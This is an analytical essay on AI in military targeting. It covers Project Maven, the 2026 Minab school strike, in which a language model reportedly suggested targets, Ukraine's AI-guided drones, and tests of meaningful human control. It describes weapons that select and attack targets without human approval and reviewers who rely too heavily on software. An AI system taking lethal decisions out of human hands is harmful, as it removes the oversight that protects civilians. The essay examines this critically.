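The Pentagon's Project Maven began as an attempt to use software to analyse drone video. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took its place. The project developed computer vision to spot objects, and later a single display that combines many sources of data. US forces had begun to use the algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars that draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

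A 2019 strike in Syria shows the uses and limits of such software. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, and most of their surveillance was aimed at it. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

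If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside or whether they posed a threat. This is the distinction Wood draws between trusting a system to recognise things and trusting it to show that an attack is lawful. The software also affected what the commander had to decide, because no one would have attacked a vehicle that nobody had noticed.

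Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased after Maven came to Somalia and finds no evidence that the early system reduced it. This weakens confident claims that AI has made American strikes safer, but it doesn't establish that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes that relied on Maven remains classified, and a change in the pace of the campaign or in the rules for attack could also have raised deaths. The official who led Maven's integration told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than other American wars of the time.

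There is also little public information about later use. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and an official at US Central Command said that Maven had helped to identify them. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about individual American strikes. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published the same year showed that Maven was roughly 60 per cent accurate at recognising objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are too old to describe the system used in Iran. They also do not show how well people and software perform together, since analysts might catch most of the software's errors or might accept them.

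Commanders have praised Maven mainly for its speed. According to the Brennan Center, an American legal research institute, military leaders say it has greatly reduced the time needed to identify and strike targets, but many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. This average does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many people can work at once and prepare targets in advance.

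The Washington Post reported in March that the military was using Maven to generate and prioritise targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier reports cited by The Decoder. A similar number of targets were struck, but they may not have been the same ones, so the similarity doesn't show that people accepted nearly everything the software suggested. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process vast amounts of information and that humans kept the final say on what to attack and when.

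The speed of preparing target lists is better documented than the quality of the checks on them. Bloomberg reported in September that in earlier conflicts, staff could take hours to assemble lists of proposed targets and check that each one suited the aims of the operation. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped cut much of this work to minutes before the attack on Iran.

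### The school in Minab

On that first day, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead differ. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. In April, the city's prosecutor said 156 people had died, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, gives the Iranian figure as 168 dead, including 123 children aged 7 to 12. An early count was at least 175.

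The US military has not published its findings. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial internal inquiry had found US forces likely responsible, and in July a group of Democratic senators demanded the results of the investigation (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October officials were telling Bloomberg that the full inquiry had been nearly complete for months and that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was ongoing. By late November it had still not named the cause, according to 72news.ru's account of The Atlantic's reporting (*Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*, 2026).

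Most of what we know about the cause therefore comes from leaks. Bloomberg interviewed more than two dozen current and former US officials, who spoke anonymously, and other outlets have repeated its findings.

The best-supported explanation is old data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Commercial satellite images showed that by 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances, and that by 2018 it had a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the main database. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting the entry, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*.

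NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* also cites a New York Times report that the planners relied on a seven-year-old satellite picture in which no school appeared. This is slightly puzzling, because imagery from early 2019 should have shown the features visible in 2018. The planners may have used an older picture, or one that showed the details poorly. Only the full report is likely to explain this.

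There is also considerable evidence that human checking was weak. Officials told Bloomberg that no member of the teams that work to reduce civilian harm reviewed the site before the attack. The Pentagon had cut those teams. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon launched a programme in 2022 to map where civilians were and analyse the risks before an attack, and ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told her that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. Ending the programme was a political decision that would have made strikes more dangerous whatever software the planners used.

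The evidence about AI is more ambiguous. The officials said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, which it didn't do. This resembles an error of omission, except that the missing alert would have protected Iranian children rather than the operator's own side. Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. No published evidence shows that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself.

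Some people have rejected the focus on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported this view from its sources in March, well before Bloomberg's more detailed account. NDTV's *Will Find You* (2026) reports that a former CIA director said in November that a human had made the decision, with help from AI in the targeting. NDTV presents his remark as a rebuttal of Bloomberg's findings, but both can be true, because a person can make the final decision and still rely too much on software.

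In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026) places responsibility with the institution. Crootof compares Minab with an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and another American strike in 2021 that killed 10 civilians. The 2015 strike happened before Maven was in use anywhere, so the United States could make such a mistake without this software.

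On present evidence, the school was on the target list because of an outdated entry, and AI was not the source of that entry. Reliance on AI may explain why nobody removed the school, but we can't tell how much difference it made. Staff working slowly without Maven might have trusted the same entry, or they might have had time to order a new image. The school was a fixed building that had been visible from above for years, the kind of target for which NATO's long planning process, as Ekelhof describes it, should offer the most protection. But that process only helps if someone checks whether the list's description of the building is still correct.

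### Better information or quicker assent?

Minab also provides one of the better arguments for decision support. The people who needed the analyst's 2019 note did not see it, and software that combines databases could have shown it to them. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag facts that could disqualify a target. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these functions had already found some anomalies. The IDF similarly says its own tools give analysts more relevant and recent information and reduce mistakes.

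This is plausible, because an analyst who has to search ten systems by hand will miss things, and a tired one will miss more. Software could also show the evidence against a target as prominently as the evidence for it. But the benefit depends on what the software is designed to look for. A program built to find targets may do that very well and still have no function for detecting a playground. The reports of anomalies come from one unnamed person who gave no figures, so it is too early to say how many mistakes the new functions prevent.

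The opposite worry is that approval becomes a formality. If most proposals look sound, reviewers have little reason to examine each one closely, and a large number of proposals discourages them further. As Ynetnews reported it, an Israeli officer said of the demand from above, "They were always pressuring us, to provide more targets." Under such pressure, an analyst who rejects a target has to find another. The software makes the demand easy to meet, which may lead commanders to expect more targets.

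Greater accuracy would not necessarily reduce the total harm. Suppose that staff working by hand propose 10 targets a day, of which 5 per cent are wrong, and that software helps them propose 100 a day, of which 2 per cent are wrong. If the force attacks them all, it hits two wrong targets a day instead of one every two days, a fourfold increase even though the error rate has fallen by more than half. If the commander still attacked only 10 targets a day, the lower error rate would mean one mistake every five days.

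Whether faster software protects civilians depends largely on whether a force uses the time saved to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets. A commander may have a legitimate reason to attack more targets, for example if hitting missile launchers quickly stops them from firing at a city. That reason is weaker for a building the enemy has not used in years.

The Pentagon also appears to have cut back on checking. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut its civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the staff's work. An assistant could help a team of experts cover more cases, but it is a poor replacement for the team if the remaining staff have no time to question its output. In that case, both the target recommendation and the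 check on it could depend on software.

### Is 20 seconds a norm?

A usual review time becomes a norm, rather than just a habit, when people regard it as proper and object if a colleague departs from it. The claims about Lavender offer some evidence of this. If officers had sweeping approval to adopt the lists, then their superiors accepted quick reviews. The pressure for more targets would also have made a slow reviewer unpopular. But the published accounts do not describe anyone being reprimanded for checking too carefully, which would be stronger evidence. B.'s remark about checks that people made at first suggests that the standard may have developed through use, as Huelss would expect.

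The 90 per cent figure is a different case. If commanders knew the error rate and approved the system anyway, they set a policy. That policy could have become a norm later, for example if officers came to regard one wrong name in ten as normal for any targeting program and applied the same figure to the next one. The accounts of Lavender, which cover one program in one war, show no sign of that.

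The IDF insists that analysts examine each target independently, rather than arguing that 20 seconds is enough, which suggests that it does not think it could defend such a short review in public. If +972's sources are right, officers followed one standard inside their units while the army publicly claimed to follow another, which is the split Bode and Huelss describe between organisational and public appropriateness. If the IDF is right, written rules governed what the analysts did, and Lavender is evidence against the theory. The case can't support either view until this factual dispute is settled.

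In the American case, investigators reportedly treated reliance on Maven as a failure, so expecting it to catch old data had not become an accepted standard throughout the military. The response so far may still move the standard in that direction. Palantir's new functions do part of the checking that staff had wrongly assumed the software already did. If staff now leave that checking to Maven, the expectation that investigators criticised will have become normal practice. The Pentagon's revised doctrine of April 2026, which describes a future in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, is at least compatible with such a change.

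Outside the armed forces, a UN fact-finding mission applied the legal duty to verify targets without lowering it to match the speed of the software. In September 2026, it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab, citing the failure to take feasible precautions to verify the target. The mission evidently thought the attackers could have checked more, even during an operation with more than 1,000 targets a day. Its report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes, and the White House dismissed the UN body behind it.

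## What happens when the weapon makes the final choice?

When software recommends a target, the analyst who approves it at least has a particular building or person to check. With some weapons, a person gives the last approval before anyone has found the target. The best-known examples are loitering munitions, expendable aircraft that carry a warhead and wait over an area before striking. Many small attack drones now have a related feature called terminal guidance, software that steers them through the last part of an attack.

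### From launch to impact

The Israeli company IAI developed the Harpy, one of the first loitering munitions, in the 1980s to destroy air defence radars. The operator chooses an area and a set of radio frequencies before launch. The Harpy flies there and can stay in the air for nine hours, searching for a radar that matches. When it detects one, it dives at the source without anyone's approval. If the radar crew switches it off, the Harpy breaks off its dive and resumes searching.

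Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, compare the Harpy with its successor, the Harop, which adds a camera and a two-way data link. IAI describes four points at which the operator can control the Harop: choosing the waiting area, redirecting the aircraft in flight, checking a possible target on video before approving an attack, and calling off the dive and trying again.

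Terminal guidance usually starts later in the flight. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers using its camera feed. When a lorry appears, the pilot marks it. The software then locks on, following the lorry from one video frame to the next and steering the drone towards it. The pilot may be able to cancel the attack while the radio link works.

Long-range drones need more help from software because they may lose satellite navigation on the way. According to a Ukrainian ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), onboard software locates the drone by comparing roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite images. Near the target, the drone switches from manual to autonomous control, and the software analyses live video to identify military equipment.

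Lock-on and recognition leave people with very different decisions, though the two are easy to confuse from outside. Lock-on software follows an object that a person has picked. Recognition software compares everything in view with a target profile and can either pick the object itself or suggest one to the pilot. The table shows the last decision a person makes in each case.

| How the weapon works | What a person chooses last | What the weapon does afterwards | Can a person still abort? |
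|---|---|---|---|
| Harop with video approval | One object on the screen | Tracks it and dives | Yes, while the link works |
| FPV drone with lock-on | One object on the screen | Follows it and hits it | Yes, while the link works |
| Drone that recognises and selects targets | An area, a time and a type of target | Finds an object, selects it and hits it | Only with a working link and someone watching |
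| Harpy in its original form | An area and radar frequencies | Finds a radar, selects it and hits it | No |

In the first two cases a person approves a strike. In the other two, a person approves a launch.

### Why jamming moves the decision

A jammer drowns out the operator's signal with radio noise. It tends to work best near the target, where the drone is close to the jammer and far from its operator, and where the operator would take a last look. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team in late 2024 and early 2025, found standard FPV drones "highly susceptible" to jamming (Axe, 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*). An unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in the summer of 2024 that the hit rate of manually flown drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

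How much of the decision moves to software depends on how far the drone is from its target when it loses its link to the pilot. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last kilometre in 36 seconds. If the pilot locks on to a lorry a kilometre away and then loses the link, the pilot's judgement is 36 seconds old when the drone hits, which isn't much worse than firing an ordinary missile. But if the link fails 20 kilometres away, the drone has another 12 minutes to fly, and the pilot can't lock on to the lorry because it is not yet in view. The designers must either accept that the drone will miss moving targets or let software find one.

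Operating a weapon without a radio link has advantages even when nobody is jamming. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* notes that a link may reveal a weapon's location and always causes some delay between a command and its execution.

Some drones resist jamming while keeping a person in control until impact. They unroll a fibre-optic cable behind them, and radio noise cannot interrupt the signal inside it. Bohdan, a Ukrainian pilot, expected such drones to become more common, although the cable limits how far and how freely they can fly. His unit had tried AI targeting, and he told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" that coped badly with vehicles moving over uneven ground. That assessment may be out of date. Jamming still pushes designers towards automatic targeting, but the cable gives them an alternative.

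Somebody also has to decide whether a drone that loses its link should continue the attack, fly home or destroy itself. Bode and Watts recommend measures that deactivate or destroy the weapon in that case. A force under heavy jamming would probably find this a serious drawback, since it would lose many of the drones it bought terminal guidance for.

### Ukraine in 2025 and 2026

The number of guided drones has grown quickly. In March 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported analyst Kateryna Bondar's figure of 10,000 AI-guided drones, though she cautioned that the real total might be much higher. She estimated that Ukraine wanted to raise the AI-guided share of its drone purchases from 0.5 per cent to at least 50 per cent that year, or about a million drones. This goal does not show how many Ukraine received. Axe dates the first large-scale use of AI targeting on FPV drones to 2025, and on fixed-wing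 "middle strike" drones to 2026.

The Hornet, the most prominent of the newer drones, is made by an American company founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, puts the range of drones of this kind at 30 to 200 kilometres and their cost in the thousands of dollars. In September, a defence source told the publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). That figure, about 110 a day, rests on a single unnamed source, but it is plausible given how many strikes on Russian supply routes other observers describe.

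Hit rates are much less certain. Breaking Defense reported that AI-assisted drones were three or four times as likely to hit as remotely controlled ones and described a twelve-fold increase in killing power. The twelve-fold figure doesn't follow from the others. If Ukraine bought the same number of drones and half of them became three or four times as likely to hit, it would get only about 2 to 2.5 times as many hits. The three- or four-fold improvement also fits poorly with the 30 to 50 per cent hit rate that the Ukrainian official gave for manual drones, because tripling 50 per cent would give 150 per cent. The figures may describe different drones, pilots or levels of jamming.

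Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* repeats a claim by a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones that the Hornet's success rate exceeds 80 per cent. The channel has no obvious reason to advertise an American product, but it may want to alarm Russian commanders into acting, and it is unclear whether the figure includes drones shot down on the way. RSIS counts 130 analyst-assessed strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. Dividing that count by the number of Hornets launched to get a success rate would be misleading, because the two figures cover different months and analysts can count only the strikes they learn of.

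Pilots' reports give some evidence that terminal guidance helps, but weaker evidence of how much. One pilot, Mex, said he could not have hit what seemed to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away without it, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*. A fair estimate would require records of all launches, including failures, with and without guidance, against similar targets and under similar jamming.

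None of these figures shows whether people or software chose the targets. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which predates the Hornet campaign, found that Ukrainian systems used AI for recognition, tracking and last-mile navigation but typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. RSIS writes that the newer drones home in "semi-autonomously". Janes' reference work describes the Hornet's optical system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously, though this capability may not have been used in these strikes. When the defence source says that most strikes used "AI guidance and targeting", it could mean that pilots marked lorries and the software completed the attack, or that the software also picked the lorries. The first reading fits CSIS's account better, but a force that launches 110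 drones a day has an obvious reason to want software that picks the targets too.

The word "autonomous" adds to the confusion because it can describe navigation alone, as when a drone follows a stored route to a refinery that a person chose. On the same day as the Janes report, the Russian state agency Tass quoted a Russian security source who said that most Ukrainian drones fly autonomously along pre-programmed routes, while some of those sent against high-value targets remain "under active control".

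Russia's use is harder to assess. Bode and Watts wrote in April 2023 that both sides had claimed to have loitering munitions with autonomous targeting and had implied that they intended to use this feature. The Russian Lancet-3 was one of only two weapons in their study for which they found mention of AI. ISW's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes later Russian attacks on Ukrainian supply lines with fibre-optic drones, glide bombs and Geran-2 drones, the Russian version of the Iranian Shahed. A pilot can steer a fibre-optic drone through its cable until impact, so the use of these drones is not evidence that Russia lets software choose targets.

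Ukrainian companies are also putting terminal guidance on interceptor drones, which attack other drones in the air. According to *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*, dozens of companies are working on this, and automatic target detection for interceptors is a priority for Ukraine's forces in 2026. A mistake in the air is less likely to kill civilians than one on a road, but falling wreckage can still hurt people, and friendly aircraft may be flying nearby.

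### Did a drone act alone in Libya?

The most famous alleged use of an autonomous weapon shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish whether a weapon made the final choice. In March 2020, Libya's UN-recognised government, backed by Turkey, began an offensive against General Khalifa Haftar's forces. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that combat drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", among them the Kargu-2, had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and convoys. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a seven-kilogram quadcopter that can fly for half an hour. The Panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

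This wording leaves open whether a machine attacked people on its own, although many journalists took it to mean that one had, for the first time. Because of the "or", a remotely controlled aircraft may have hit a particular convoy. A weapon programmed to attack without a data link may still have had a working one, with an operator approving each strike. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also points out that the Panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. The Panel's list of arms transfers also includes an Israeli-made Harpy, so the Kargu-2 may not have been the most autonomous weapon in Libya.

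The manufacturer's statements do not settle the matter. Before the report appeared, STM advertised the Kargu-2 with both autonomous and manual modes. In a 2018 video, it promised that the drone could "autonomously fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates". This suggests that a person would at least choose the place, but the video also showed the drone detecting a pick-up truck. After the report, STM said the drone used autonomy only for navigation and an operator fully controlled every strike. Its chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pushed the button. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed how it described the drone rather than the drone itself. This seems the most likely explanation, but it is inferred from the fact that the wording changed just after the bad publicity.

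STM's new wording suggests that the company thought customers or the public still expected a person to approve each strike. If military practice had already made attacks without human approval acceptable, STM would have had little reason to deny that its drone could carry them out. Public criticism therefore seems to have affected how a manufacturer described its weapon, much as the older accounts of norms would predict. Outsiders can't tell whether it also affected how crews used the weapon.

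Wreckage alone would not show whether a person or the weapon made the final choice, because the same camera, computer and warhead can work in either mode. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, explains that a hard-to-detect difference in software can separate full autonomy from complete human control. He proposes that investigators check after an attack, using methods from drone forensics. Stored video, records of commands and the software version could show whether an operator approved the target. But the warhead may destroy the drone's memory, and the force that launched the drone may hold the only other copy of the data. Anews notes that although such weapons are far more common than in 2020, public information often does not establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

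The difficulty of verification can also serve as an excuse. According to Lawfare, opponents of past arms control treaties sometimes claimed that verification was impossible when they disliked the treaty for other reasons. A government that wanted to show its operators approved each strike could keep the records and let outsiders inspect a sample.

### What Bode and Watts found

Bode and Watts's 2023 study examines loitering munitions, as their earlier one examined air defence. They catalogued 24 weapons that at least 16 states have acquired, and looked at their use in Libya, in Ukraine and in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. They relied mostly on brochures, official statements and press reports. All 24 weapons seem to have some automatic navigation, and at least eight have software for recognising targets or objects. Most makers say that a person must approve each strike, and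 most of the weapons reportedly allow a person to abort one.

Their main claim is that loitering munitions make it harder to predict when, where and against whom a force uses violence, and that this weakens human control even if a person remains formally in the loop. They argue that a weapon that can search a larger area for longer may encounter situations nobody foresaw, and that its operator may be close to the front, short of time and inclined to trust the software. One Polish manufacturer says a single operator can control ten of its Warmate munitions at once. If all ten found a target in the same minute, the operator would have six seconds for each.

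The weapons also attack more kinds of target than they used to. The early ones attacked radars, which give off a signal unlike that of most civilian objects. Of the 24 weapons in the catalogue, 14 can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people, and makers market several for fighting in cities. Recognising a person or a lorry does not establish that an attack would be lawful, as with the vehicle that Maven detected in Syria.

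This last argument seems the strongest. The argument about range and endurance is weaker because it depends on who selects the target. Bode and Watts treat the Harop's nine hours in the air as a source of uncertainty, but an operator who approves each strike can use those hours to watch a building and wait until the civilians have left. A fast missile doesn't give the operator that time. Long endurance reduces control mainly when the weapon picks its own target or the operator has stopped paying attention.

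The study's conclusions about norms are also in some tension. Bode and Watts write that loitering munitions have set "problematic precedents" for human control. Yet they also find that direct human approval of each target is widely accepted, and they urge states to affirm this "current standard". Both could be true if people approve every strike but do it badly. The study's sources can't show this because they don't provide evidence of what operators checked. Bode and Watts acknowledge that manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy, and say they do not know which functions forces use in combat. Their study makes a good case that many weapons could operate without human approval after little technical change, but it shows much less about how crews exercise that approval today.

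During the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, Azerbaijan reportedly flew old biplanes by remote control into range of Armenian air defences, and Harops then homed in on the radars tracking the biplanes. IAI says the Harop has a human in the loop, while some analysts say it homes in on radars autonomously. It is unclear from public accounts of these attacks whether an operator approved each dive.

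### Is choosing the area enough?

Someone could reply that a person who chooses the area, the time and the type of target has made the decision that matters, and the weapon merely carries it out. Roorda's view that a force may exercise its judgement before launch lends some support to this. Weapons that guide themselves are also not new. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* mentions the Javelin anti-tank missile, which homes in on heat after the soldier has fired it, and thousands of air-to-air missiles with autonomous guidance. Few people think a soldier who fires a Javelin has given up control.

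Keeping a person involved until the end could even make matters worse. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* argues that monitoring a weapon until impact, and perhaps aborting the attack, is often a task at which people are likely to make deadly mistakes. The Patriot and *Vincennes* cases support this concern. An operator with a flickering picture and two seconds left may call off a good attack or let a bad one continue.

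The reply works well for the Javelin, because the soldier normally sees a particular tank before firing and the missile arrives within seconds, but it works less well for a weapon that waits. Suppose a commander expects a military convoy on a country road between five and six in the morning, when no civilians drive there, and launches a munition that will attack the first lorry it recognises. The convoy comes on 90 mornings out of 100. If the munition switches itself off at six, it hits the convoy 90 times and nothing the other 10 times. If it can wait for nine hours, then on those other 10 mornings it is still circling at seven, when farmers drive their lorries to market. The commander has chosen the same road and type of target in both cases, but with the longer wait, up to one launch in ten ends with an attack on a farmer.

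A long wait is also worse than it first appears, because it is evidence that the commander's assumption was wrong that day. The munition in the example is still waiting at seven only because the convoy did not come. A person watching would probably notice this and call off the attack, but a weapon that has no link, or that nobody is watching, keeps applying a description that was suitable at five o'clock.

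PAX's *Increasing complexity* (2023) lists conditions that make older defensive weapons easier to control: the user knows roughly where the weapon will apply force, the user is in the same place and can switch it off, and the target profile is simple, such as a missile in the sky. A ship's gun meets all three. The munition over the country road meets the first only loosely and may fail the other two. A Harpy searching for radars over the open sea would do better because few civilians are there, though ships also carry radars and the user would be far away.

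Flight time puts some limit on how long a munition can wait. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* contrasts loitering munitions with mines, which can stay in place for long periods, but adds that some munitions can land, refuel and fly again. A commander can also set a much shorter limit than the battery or fuel allows. In the example, a one-hour limit prevents every attack on a farmer without requiring a radio link or better software, and the commander loses only some munitions. The limit would help much less on a road that soldiers and civilians use at the same time.

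Choosing the area, time and target type can be a real decision about an attack. But if it always counted as one, so would laying a minefield, and the word "decision" would mean almost nothing.

### Has approval moved to the launch?

In January 2023, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called attacks without a human in the loop "a logical and inevitable next step". Yaroslav Honchar, a Ukrainian officer, said Ukraine had not crossed this line "yet". His use of the word "line" suggests that he still saw human approval as a standard, though one that might not last.

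By 2026 many Ukrainian drones could complete an attack after losing contact with their pilots, but this alone doesn't mean that approving a launch has replaced approving a strike. If a pilot marks the target before losing contact, a person has still approved that strike. Necessity also explains much of the change, since a pilot whose signal is jammed cannot approve anything. Better evidence of a new norm would be crews letting the software choose even when they had a working link and a clear picture, and commanders criticising those who insisted on looking first, since jamming could not explain either.

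## What would make human control real?

An operator with a working link and a clear picture may still have no real influence on what a weapon hits if, for example, the picture arrives two seconds before impact. Scholars have therefore proposed tests of whether a person's part in an attack amounts to control. Some concern the operator's role at the moment of attack, and others concern decisions that people made long before.

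An invented case shows where the tests disagree. An army uses an armed drone to guard a road into a village. The drone's software flags a pickup truck as an armed enemy vehicle. The truck is 150 metres from the first houses and moving at 36 kilometres an hour, so it will reach them in 15 seconds. The drone will attack before then unless its supervising operator presses a button to cancel. What looks like a gun on the truck might be a bundle of irrigation pipes.

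Fifteen seconds is not unusually short. Puscas writes that Patriot operators in 2003 had 10 seconds to veto the computer's choice, although according to the British inquiry, the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

### What the operator must know

Bode and Watts drew three conditions for meaningful human control from their study of air defence. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses, have an adequate understanding of the situation, and be able to scrutinise the system's choice. Scrutiny requires sources of information besides the system's output. They also assume that the operator can abort the attack. They want international law to treat these conditions as hard limits on the weapons that states may develop.

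In the case of the truck, the operator can learn the software's weaknesses beforehand, such as that it confuses pipes with gun barrels, and so know what to look for. Understanding the situation depends on whether the operator has been watching the road all morning or has just turned from another screen. Scrutiny is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose it takes 3 seconds to notice and read the alert, 4 to study the picture, and 10 to call a lookout in the village and get an answer. The total is 17 seconds, which is too long. If the lookout is already on the line and answers in 3 seconds, the total falls to 10, so whether the same operator with the same software passes the test could depend on the radio channel.

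These conditions address several causes of the air defence accidents, which is a good reason to take them seriously. But they set no threshold, so an army could declare that its operators understand the situation well enough, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

### Different levels for different weapons

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that the level of human control should vary with the weapon and its use, rather than follow a single standard. They give three reasons for involving a person: a person can stop a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, can bear criminal responsibility for an unlawful attack, and is a moral agent, which a machine is not. They propose rules of the form "if the weapon is used in this way, then it requires this level of control". The conditions cover the weapon's task,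 surroundings and capabilities, and the required level is one of five adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Who does what | Where the model allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses one | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | By agreement among states, for targets that people chose during planning, or where no civilians are present, as on the high seas |
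| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can cancel | By agreement among states, for purely defensive systems that attack only objects such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks without further human involvement | Nowhere |

The truck has people in it, is close to civilians and was not on any list of planned targets. The model therefore requires level 1 or 2, but the drone operates at level 4, so it fails the test however skilled its operator is. The army could keep the software if it only suggested the truck and waited for a person to choose it.

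The difference between cancelling and approving matters most when the operator does nothing. Suppose the operator fails to respond in time to 10 of 100 alerts. With a cancel button, the drone attacks those 10 vehicles, which nobody has assessed. If it needs approval, it attacks none of them, though some armed trucks may get through. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that automation bias is worse when a person can only override decisions the machine has already made.

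But their levels describe who acts and barely cover how well. An operator who clicks on the only suggested target after two seconds has formally met level 2. They see this problem and also require training and displays that people can understand. Their model therefore needs something like Bode and Watts's conditions to work.

Amoroso and Tamburrini think that supervision with a veto may be enough for air defence systems such as Phalanx or Iron Dome, while Bode and Watts argue that air defence is where human control has already become meaningless. Both could be partly right. A veto gives a person little control over a single shot from a weapon that reacts in six seconds. Phalanx may still be acceptable, but mainly because it shoots at missiles in fairly controlled surroundings. Human supervision matters much less.

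### Control through command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that control is the wrong goal for increasingly autonomous machines. They propose extending mission command to machines. Under this practice, which many Western armed forces endorse, a commander states the purpose of an operation, its limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves the method to subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues point out that direct control depends on a link that an enemy can jam, and that waiting for a person gives up the speed that armies want from autonomy. Designers and officers would limit the machine's range of choices, test it and train with it, rather than try to predict everything it will do. The military unit as a whole would be accountable for the result.

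In the invented case, the commander might have ordered the drone that morning to stop armed vehicles, never to fire within 100 metres of a house, and to report anything it could not classify. When the software flags the truck, the drone may attack within the next 5 seconds. Whether this standard is met depends on whether the order was sensible and the testing thorough, and hardly at all on the operator's reaction.

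*Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2019 essay by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, also places the most meaningful control before the attack, in deciding which targets to attack and under what conditions. It also calls for certification, meaning proof that a weapon identifies targets better than people do in similar circumstances. For the drone, this would mean testing it against trained operators, who would also have 15 seconds, on many trucks, some carrying guns and some pipes. The professor doubts that machine vision could pass such a test with moving targets in unfamiliar places. The software has improved in the seven years since, but the army would still have to run the test.

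Certifying the weapon is not enough if people choose the wrong target. The essay's example is the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where an American guided bomb killed three journalists in 1999. The bomb hit the coordinates it was given, but they were wrong and the review had not caught the error. The school in Minab seems to have been a similar case.

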